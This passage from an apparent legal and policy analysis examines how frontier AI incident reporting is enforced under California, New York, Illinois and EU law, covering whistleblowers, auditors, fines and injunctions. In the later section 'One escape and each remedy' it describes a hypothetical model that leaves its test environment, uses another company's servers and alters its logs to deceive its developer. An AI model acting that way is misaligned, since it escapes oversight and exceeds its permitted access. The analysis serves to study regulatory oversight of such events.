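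However, the exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security purposes. A plaintiff could still sue, and the company might have to hand over documents before a court accepted the defence. The exemption would protect an honest company from losing a case but not necessarily from the expense of fighting one. A stronger exemption would leave customers with less recourse if companies used safety as a pretext.

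Critics fear that the industry's request for an antitrust exemption is a pretext for limiting competition. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported similar worries among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, regard the request as a ruse. The scope of the request has also raised suspicion. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that companies had sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

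Other opponents think existing law is sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

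Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One pointed to industries' long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision that refused to let professional engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. On that reasoning, a court could not excuse an agreement that suppresses competition merely because it makes AI safer.

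The Schiff-Banks bill covers both information exchange and agreements to delay models, and the two deserve separate answers. The case for exempting information exchange is fairly weak, because the Forum's members have been sharing vulnerabilities since 2025 under existing law, and a new policy statement modelled on the 2014 one could reassure them about sharing incidents and near misses. Companies have a stronger need for an exemption for agreements to delay models, which carry much more legal risk, but these agreements are also more likely to harm customers and smaller rivals. Congress could require developers to share safety findings without deciding whether to let them slow down together.

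## How unreported information comes to light

A developer that misses a reporting deadline has broken the law, but courts and agencies cannot act until they learn there was something to report. The incidents of 2026 became public mainly through a victim and the companies themselves. When an event hurts no outsider and the company prefers to hide it, a regulator has to rely on employees, outside evaluators, government testers and the company's own records. A developer tempted to stay silent will consider how likely each of these sources is to expose it.

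### Employees

Staff often know about a problem before it causes an incident. In a letter to OpenAI dated 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the newest models were poorly monitored in testing. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter. Such a warning is not a critical safety incident, so California could have learned of it only from the employees.

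S.B. 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text that FindLaw publishes, a developer may not punish them for disclosing information, or use a policy or contract to prevent the disclosure, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated S.B. 53. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

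Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations to a government agency or a manager. It protects an engineer on an unrelated team who tells Cal OES that the company missed its 15-day deadline, but not one who reports a serious danger that involves no legal violation.

Gaps in the reporting duty also weaken whistleblower protection. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold, so an OpenAI employee who took it to the Attorney General could not have cited the failure to report it as a violation. The employee would have needed evidence of some other violation, or reasonable cause to believe that the breach showed a danger above S.B. 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, New York's general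 whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use this process, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone with an honest but weakly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section of the law if the company retaliates. LawAI also notes that nothing expressly stops a company from trying to identify the author of a report, which is easier when few people may use the channel.

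An employee who sues must show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons unrelated to the disclosure. Courts can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider how the retaliation affects other employees' willingness to speak. An appeal does not suspend the order. These rules are much stronger than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

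### How the final text narrowed the protection

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. A mid-2025 analysis of the bill by the California Senate Judiciary Committee supports the point about eligibility. It described protection for employees who disclosed critical risks or misstatements about how a developer managed them, and did not limit that protection to staff who handle incident risk.

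The change has less effect on reports of misstatements, because S.B. 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee can still report one as a violation of law. Its effect on reports of dangers that break no law depends on who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. It could also include information security staff, because the whistleblower section counts a theft of model weights that damages property as a critical safety incident, whereas the reporting section requires death or injury. A court may have to decide who is covered.

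Contractors are a clearer omission, since frontier developers often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. S.B. 53 also does not protect outside evaluation companies. It does not expressly protect people who go to the press, even in an emergency, and it may not cover disclosures to members of Congress. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects to another exclusion, for risks from lawful federal activity, and cites the atomic tests in Nevada as lawful activity that did great harm.

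The Attorney General's office can make up for some of these weaknesses by handling reports well. The statute does not require it to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, want the office to provide anonymous and secure channels, strong confidentiality policies and prompt responses. They cite research showing that companies improve their internal procedures when regulators take whistleblowers seriously.

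The European channel is open to more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects current and former staff, contractors, volunteers and shareholders. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which would matter in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Authorities must keep the source's identity confidential. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Act applies the directive to breaches of its own rules, and the AI Office has run an online reporting tool since November 2025. The directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risk, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip but would probably still depend on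 California law to challenge a dismissal.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in their outside inquiry into the breach.

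The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had hired to help analyse the logs of the breach. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

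OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

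The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak, whose job included communicating with METR, says OpenAI told him the problem was how he did so. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, but says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Balesni called the firing pretextual, and Korbak believes his safety warnings were the real reason. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

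Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without the findings of OpenAI's investigation. The House Democrats asked for some of those findings, including what the three had shared and with whom, and set a deadline of 13 November. The firings may make other staff more cautious, whatever the reason for them. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute.

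S.B. 53 would give the three limited help if they sued. METR is neither a public authority nor a manager, so the law does not protect what the three told it. The law can protect warnings to executives, and Balesni says he took his proposal to a senior executive and a board member. If a court found that he was a covered employee, that he had reasonable cause to believe the designs posed a catastrophic danger, and that his warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

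### Confidentiality agreements and safety reporting

Developers have good reasons to stop staff from passing secrets to outsiders, and S.B. 53 lets them do so unless the recipient is one the law names. The law does not name private evaluators such as METR. Whether an engineer's frank conversation with METR counts as misconduct therefore depends on what the company has permitted, and the company also judges whether the engineer went beyond that.

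The conflict is sharpest when the secret information concerns the source of the danger. The three researchers had warned about new model designs that could increase capabilities while making models harder to understand or control. Those designs are also among the most valuable things a developer owns. In October, Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. It told employees to share information with them but excluded some categories, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. METR may therefore see how Anthropic's models behave without learning about a design choice that explains the behaviour.

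Clear written rules would remove some of the risk for staff. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. A regulator could go further by approving particular evaluators to receive information from employees. No contract could then prevent an employee from speaking to those evaluators, who would still have to keep commercial secrets from everyone except the regulator.

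### What outside evaluators and auditors can see

An evaluator needs access to more than the finished model to find an unreported incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best current third-party assessments don't make extensive use of non-public information, which is standard in audits in older industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

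In the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal records, and their report revealed the scale of the attack. But they called the investigation brief, and OpenAI limited its scope to protect its intellectual property. METR said that OpenAI had also redacted some of the findings METR could share from a later pilot, in which outside researchers worked inside the company. The AI laws in force require developers to report incidents but do not require evaluators to do so. An evaluator that went to a regulator against its client's wishes would risk being sued and losing future access, and S.B. 53 would not protect it.

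California's new audit laws do little to change this. Governor Newsom signed S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405 on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that S.B. 813 creates a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organisations", while A.B. 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. A developer that hires one gains some help in lawsuits over harm from its model, where the audit is relevant but not conclusive.

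A registered auditor's report must cover whether the company followed its own safety standards and how it should correct any deficiencies. The verification organisations must report annually to a state agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but they do not have to include what they found at a particular developer. An organisation that discovered an unreported critical safety incident could therefore meet this duty without mentioning it. In September, Newsom asked experts to consider placing these organisations on site at frontier developers and having them check companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. Either change would give them a better chance of finding unreported incidents.

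The White House has moved faster but has asked for less. The accord of 29 September committed the signatories to "four layers of controls and audits" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). On 3 December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In October Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety,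 US Competitiveness*). Under that arrangement, a board could learn of a hidden incident that the government might not hear about.

Some federal proposals would close this gap. Anthropic's draft bill, with its 72-hour rule for outside evaluators, would do so in part. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further. Government examiners would inspect each developer from the start, through a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. An incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure could trigger an extra examination, and examiners would have to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that existing standards did not address. Private auditors would join only when enough competent ones existed. In the final phase, the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk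 and the government would assign another, which would reduce auditors' temptation to please a paying client.

| Arrangement | Status | Access | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators such as METR | Voluntary | Whatever the developer allows | The developer, and the public in part |
| Illinois audits | Compulsory from 2028 | Unredacted material | The developer; state offices get a redacted copy |
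| California verification organisations | Voluntary | Depends on the contract | The developer; the state hears about methods and funding |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not specified | Possibly company boards; the government's role is unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | Regular reviews of each developer | Department of Commerce, for certain imminent risks |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | Model tests and inspection of safety practices | The regulator |

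### Government testers and victims

Government testers can discover that a model is more dangerous than its developer has reported, but they are less likely to discover a past incident. A test in December does not show whether an earlier version escaped in April. ARI argues for combining tests with inspections, because tests can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and inspections can reveal that the developer never ran the tests. In the United States, testers depend on the developer's cooperation, whereas the AI Office can demand access.

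Victims know that something happened but often cannot tell that an AI agent caused it. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations they affected, some of which might otherwise never have found out. A victim that identifies the developer can file a report through California's public portal. Companies could make reporting easier by opening their own channels, as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared company practices using material up to October 2025 and found no information on serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

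### Records

A tip or an audit can prove little if the evidence has been deleted. METR's inquiry depended on OpenAI's logs, and so did a test OpenAI described in October, in which its new monitors flagged a replay of the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If OpenAI had deleted the logs after a month, an employee's report in the autumn would have been one person's memory against the company's denial.

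The EU's Code has the strictest rule on keeping incident records, with a retention period of five years. S.B. 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted version for five years, but its reporting provisions do not specify which logs a developer must keep or for how long. A.B. 1405 requires registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, which helps only if a developer has hired one. Korbak describes disappearing messages as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They protect sources, but they also destroy evidence that could show whether a source leaked a secret or raised a legitimate concern.

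### How California can check what companies report

The fullest study of this problem is by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* describes S.B. 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what the companies say. It argues that early choices, such as how much detail to require in safety frameworks and how to sort incident reports by urgency, will shape the system for years. It also calls on California to build up its capacity for outside assessment and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

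Verification is currently the weaker half of this bargain. Cal OES starts from a brief report that the developer wrote, and its best check is a second source. If an employee tells the Attorney General about an incident and Cal OES has no matching report, officials have a specific event to ask about and a date from which to count the deadline. This works only if the two offices compare their files, because S.B. 53 sends incident reports to Cal OES and covered employees' warnings about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. LawAI urges the offices to work closely together. It also points out that a developer has a reason to tell its staff when it has filed a report, since employees who do not know may go to the Attorney General themselves.

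Officials also need enough expertise to recognise a misleading answer. The Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, and Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study, now works at Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write the study, has since joined Anthropic, so the state is recruiting from the same small group of people as the companies it oversees.

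## Fines, injunctions and declaratory judgments

A developer that withholds a report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The European Commission can impose far larger fines, and it can also demand documents, test the model and take it off the market.

### What officials can do under each law

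S.B. 53 penalises large developers for not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting a critical safety incident, or not following their own safety framework. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty section does not mention intent, so a developer that honestly misreads the definition of a critical safety incident and does not report it has still broken the law, although a court could treat the mistake as less severe. The rule on false statements, however, exempts those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

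One event can produce several violations. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a company that hides one may also depart from its framework and then mislead the public about it, for a combined maximum penalty of $3 million. Nothing in the section makes each day of delay a new violation, so a report that is a year late carries the same maximum penalty as one that is a day late.

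The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lists the same four failures and lets the state Attorney General recover up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Department of Financial Services' enforcement authority as broad, but the statute lets the department itself impose only a small penalty. After notice and a hearing, its new office can charge a large developer $1,000 for each day without a valid disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

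The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* uses New York's penalty amounts, including the $1,000 a day, and also penalizes a fifth failure, not commissioning the annual audit. As in the other two states, only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties.

In the EU, the Commission itself decides the fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) sets the maximum at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which the state laws do not require.

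The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the reporting duty, ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, refusing to take a measure that the Commission has requested, or denying access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. The measures it can request include restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. The Commission can fine a company for obstructing an inquiry even if the event under inquiry turns out not to have been reportable. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

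| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court; financial services office for disclosure statements | Attorney General, in court; emergency agency for disclosure statements | The Commission, subject to court review |
| Maximum for an unreported incident | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
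| Fault required | None stated | None stated | None stated | Intent or negligence |
| Power to compel a report | Only through other laws | Only through other laws | Only through other laws | Request for information, backed by a fine |
| Power to restrict a model | None | None over incidents | None over incidents | Yes |

### How injunctions dropped out of the state laws

A fine punishes a failure to report but does not produce the missing report. Earlier state bills would have let a court order its disclosure by authorising "injunctive or declaratory relief", the standard phrase in American statutes for injunctions and declaratory judgments.

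California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General seek injunctions and declaratory judgments, along with damages, punitive damages and legal fees. Injunctions mattered for reporting because the bill's main civil penalty applied only to a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. That penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If a developer had failed to report a model's escape that caused no harm, the Attorney General might have had no penalty to claim but could still have asked a court to order the report.

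New York's first RAISE Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These are the amounts SB 1047's percentages would give for a model that cost $100 million to train, and the Act generally covered models above that cost. It also authorised "injunctive or declaratory relief" for any violation of the section that contained the reporting duty. By its own terms, the Act took effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Governor Hochul signed it. On 27 March she signed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed the whole article and postponed its replacement to 2027. The provision for injunctive or declaratory relief therefore appears to have been in force for about a week.

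The replacement lets the Attorney General sue only "to recover a civil penalty". It follows S.B. 53, in which the word "injunctive" appears only in the section on whistleblowers. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments to S.B. 53 had also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Illinois act has no injunction clause.

New York's legislature has included an injunction clause in another AI law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* (Public.Law), which enforces the state's rules on AI companion chatbots, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop an operator that has broken the rules or is about to. The court can also impose penalties of up to $15,000 a day and order any other remedy it considers appropriate. A companion company that broke the rules for 67 days would risk a penalty of $1,005,000, more than a frontier developer would risk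 for hiding its first critical safety incident.

Law firms' summaries of the RAISE Act differ because they describe different versions of it. In January 2026 Orrick (2026) listed penalties of $10 million and $30 million with injunctive or declaratory relief, which was correct for the version Hochul had signed. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* combines the original's injunctive relief with the lower penalties the firm expected from the amendments, but neither text contains both. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports the cut to $1 million and $3 million. Davis Polk describes the final version and lists only penalties, as the statute does. It also notes that the Act does not provide for enforcement against frontier developers that make false statements about catastrophic risk. That is right for smaller developers, but section 1427 penalises a large developer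 for any statement that violates subdivision four of section 1421, which includes the ban on such statements.

### Other laws that might supply an injunction

All three states preserve remedies under existing law, so their attorneys general may be able to get an injunction by another route.

California's Unfair Competition Law offers the best route to an injunction. It lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop any unlawful business practice, and courts treat a violation of almost any other law as one. The Attorney General could argue that this includes withholding a report required by S.B. 53. A developer would reply that the legislature chose a capped penalty and deliberately left out injunctions. The Attorney General has the stronger case, because S.B. 53 does not make its penalty the only remedy and the California Supreme Court has allowed claims under the Unfair Competition Law even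 when the underlying law gave the plaintiff no right to sue.

New York's equivalent is section 63(12) of its Executive Law, which allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction against a business that engages in repeated or persistent illegality. The section would suit a case against a developer that hid a series of incidents, but a developer that hid only one could argue that it does not apply.

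Illinois is the hardest of the three to predict. Its Supreme Court has held that the state does not have to satisfy the traditional conditions for an injunction when a statute expressly authorises one. The AI law does not expressly authorise injunctions, so the Attorney General would probably have to show, among other things, that a penalty of up to $1 million is not an adequate remedy.

### How a court decides whether to order disclosure

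A plaintiff that wants a report quickly will ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a federal court grants one only if the plaintiff shows that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

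Government agencies must meet the same test. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the National Labor Relations Board asked a court to make Starbucks reinstate workers it had fired during a union campaign in Memphis. The lower courts had asked only whether the Board had reasonable cause to believe Starbucks had broken the law and whether an order would be, in the statute's words, "just and proper". The Supreme Court held that courts must apply all four parts of the usual test unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. If Congress gave the Department of Commerce a similarly general power to seek orders against AI developers, the department would have to prove that a missing report was likely to cause irreparable harm, and the court would decide for itself whether the event was reportable.

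Irreparable harm is easier to show for some kinds of information than for others. In 2006 a federal court in Washington ordered the Justice Department to process a request for records on warrantless surveillance faster, partly because the records would be worth less once the public debate had passed. The case is stronger for an unreported flaw that other developers' systems may share, since every week of delay leaves those systems exposed. A developer would argue that a court cannot undo a disclosure if the developer wins on appeal. That argument is weaker when the report goes confidentially to a government office than when the developer has to publish it.

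The whistleblower section of S.B. 53 uses much of the language from the Starbucks case. It requires a California court to grant an employee temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The legislature did not write this lower standard into the rules on incident reports.

States normally enforce their own laws in their own courts, where different tests apply. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a waste site from accepting hazardous material that the site's permit did not allow. The California Supreme Court held that when a public body will probably win, and the law it is enforcing specifically provides for injunctions, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. Because S.B. 53 does not provide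 for injunctions against developers that fail to report, the Attorney General would have to persuade the court that the Unfair Competition Law's injunction clause is enough for the presumption to apply.

California law also distinguishes orders that require an act from orders that forbid one. Courts are more reluctant to require an act before trial, and an appeal automatically suspends such an order, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021). A developer ordered to file a report could therefore appeal and withhold it for a year or more unless the appeal court intervened. S.B. 53 exempts orders that protect whistleblowers from automatic suspension, but not orders to file a report.

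### The wording of an order and the penalty for defying it

A court cannot simply order a developer to obey S.B. 53. Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do, and California courts also insist on clear terms. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), the US Supreme Court threw out a contempt finding against a union because the order told it to comply with an arbitrator's award without explaining what that required.

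A usable disclosure order would identify the event, name the office that must receive the report, list the required facts and set a date. For example, it could give a developer until noon on Friday to tell Cal OES when a named model left its test environment, what it did, and whether staff were using it internally. An order to "report all critical safety incidents" would only repeat the definition the parties were arguing about.

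If the developer disobeys, the court can hold it in civil contempt, which is meant to force compliance. Federal courts can base the fine on the harm that continued defiance would cause and on the company's resources, so a statute's cap on penalties does not limit it. In 2023 a federal judge in Washington fined Twitter for missing a deadline to hand over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. The fine started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and had to pay $350,000. Fines on that schedule would pass S.B. 53's $1 million maximum on the fifth day and reach about $51 million on the tenth.

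California courts can impose much smaller fines. The ordinary fine for contempt is at most $1,000 per act, although a judge can jail someone who is able to comply until they do. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 a day, so the total would take at least 167 days to exceed $1 million. A large developer could easily afford this, so the risk to the executives responsible would probably matter more.

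Civil contempt also requires a clear breach. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a federal court should not find someone in civil contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order prohibited the conduct. A developer that files a thin report could use this rule to argue that it complied with the order.

### When a declaratory judgment helps

A declaratory judgment is useful when both sides agree on what happened but disagree about what the law means. In S.B. 53, the undefined phrase "loss of control" and the requirement of a "materially increased" catastrophic risk both leave room for such disagreement. A ruling on either phrase would clarify what the developer must report in future. California courts see the purpose of declaratory relief as settling disputes before somebody breaks the law, and they are less willing to use it to judge past conduct.

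A developer can also sue before the law is enforced against it. In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), police had threatened to arrest a man for handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War at a shopping centre in Georgia. The US Supreme Court held that he could ask for a declaration of his rights without first being arrested. A developer that faces a genuine threat of enforcement could similarly ask a court to declare that it need not report a certain kind of event, or that the reporting law is unconstitutional.

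However, courts will not answer hypothetical questions. California officials have already said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold, so a developer with an almost identical breach would have no real dispute to bring. Litigation will also be less necessary in New York, where the new office can clarify the Act by regulation, than in California, where only the courts or the legislature can settle what the definition means.

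Violating a declaratory judgment is not contempt of court, but the judgment can strengthen later enforcement. Once a court has declared that a developer had to disclose a certain kind of event, the developer will find it hard to call its silence about a later one an honest mistake, and a court that sets penalties by severity can take that into account. In federal court, the winner can also return and ask for an injunction based on the declaration.

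### Why neither order repairs a late report

The leading American case on late safety reports concerns the Steel Company, a Chicago manufacturer. A 1986 federal law required it to report each year on the hazardous chemicals it stored and released, but it had filed nothing since the first reports were due in 1988. In 1995 an environmental group, Citizens for a Better Environment, gave notice that it intended to sue, and the company then filed all the overdue reports. The group sued anyway, asking for a declaration that the company had broken the law, civil penalties, permission to inspect its site and records, and copies of the compliance reports it sent to the government.

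In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that the federal courts could not hear the group's suit over late reports, because nothing it requested would make up for its years without the information. Nobody denied that the reports had been late, so a declaration saying so would be "seemingly worthless to all the world". The penalties would go to the US Treasury. Inspections and copies of reports might help prevent future violations, but the group had not alleged that any were imminent.

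Two years later the Court reached a different result in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina and exceeded the mercury limit in its water permit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. Friends of the Earth and other groups sued in 1992, and Laidlaw kept violating the permit afterwards, including by failing to monitor and report. The trial judge imposed a $405,800 penalty but refused an injunction, because Laidlaw had by then substantially complied with its permit. The Supreme Court held that the groups could seek the penalty even though the money went to the government, because it would discourage Laidlaw from polluting again and so protect people who used the river.

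The two cases differ mainly in whether the violations had ended when the plaintiffs sued. Private groups brought both in federal court, but a state Attorney General who sues in state court for a statutory penalty does not face the same obstacle, so California could still collect a penalty from a developer that filed months late. But the Court's reasoning about the other remedies applies equally to AI incident reports. Once the report has arrived, an injunction has nothing left to compel, and if everyone agrees that it was late, a declaration would settle nothing. A developer can bring this about by filing as soon as the Attorney General contacts it.

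The state could still ask for an injunction against future violations. *Laidlaw* helps the state, because the Court held that a defendant that stops breaking the law after being sued must show it is absolutely clear the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. A developer with a history of late reports would struggle to show this. But no order can recover the time lost to a late report. If a developer reports a flaw in its monitoring four months late, other companies may have been operating with the same flaw throughout.

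### One escape and each remedy

Suppose that in March 2027 an unreleased frontier model leaves its test environment during routine engineering work in California. It uses an outside company's servers for two days and alters its logs to hide this from its developer. Nobody is hurt, and the only S.B. 53 reporting trigger that could apply is the one for deceiving the developer. The developer is large enough to face the law's penalty. Its staff conclude in a memo that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and the company does not report it. In May an employee tells the Attorney General, whose experts disagree with the memo.

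The Attorney General would first subpoena the logs and the memo. If the company complies, the state will learn more than it would have from the brief incident report. The information will be about two months late, and the Attorney General will need to share it with Cal OES.

To seek a penalty, the Attorney General must sue and prove that the event met the definition. If the court agrees, it can order the developer to pay up to $1 million, although the memo may persuade it that the mistake was honest and justifies a lower amount. The judgment does not require the developer to report the event. If the developer wins, the state gets nothing, and a published appeal decision that the event fell outside the definition would allow every other developer in California to leave similar escapes unreported.

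The Attorney General asks for a preliminary injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. The developer's simplest response is to file the short report while denying that it had to, which would end most of the case within days. If it contests the injunction and loses in August, its appeal suspends the order. Cal OES might then receive the report in 2028, after the company has replaced the model.

Either side can ask the court for a declaratory judgment on whether a model that hides its activity and uses another company's servers has demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The ruling will probably come too late for the March escape, but the developer will know what to do about the next one. A trial judge's ruling would not bind other developers, though their lawyers would consider it when advising them.

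Any of these lawsuits would also make the escape public unless the court sealed the papers, whereas an incident report would have stayed confidential. A developer worried mainly about its reputation therefore has good reason to file the report when the Attorney General first calls.

In New York the penalty would be the same for a first violation, but an injunction would be harder to get because one unreported escape may not count as repeated illegality. In the EU, if the developer already had a similar model on the market, the Commission could ask for the logs by a set date without first proving that the escape was a serious incident. A refusal or a misleading answer could bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover, whereas in California the company could resist by contesting the definition of an incident.

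### Enforcement so far

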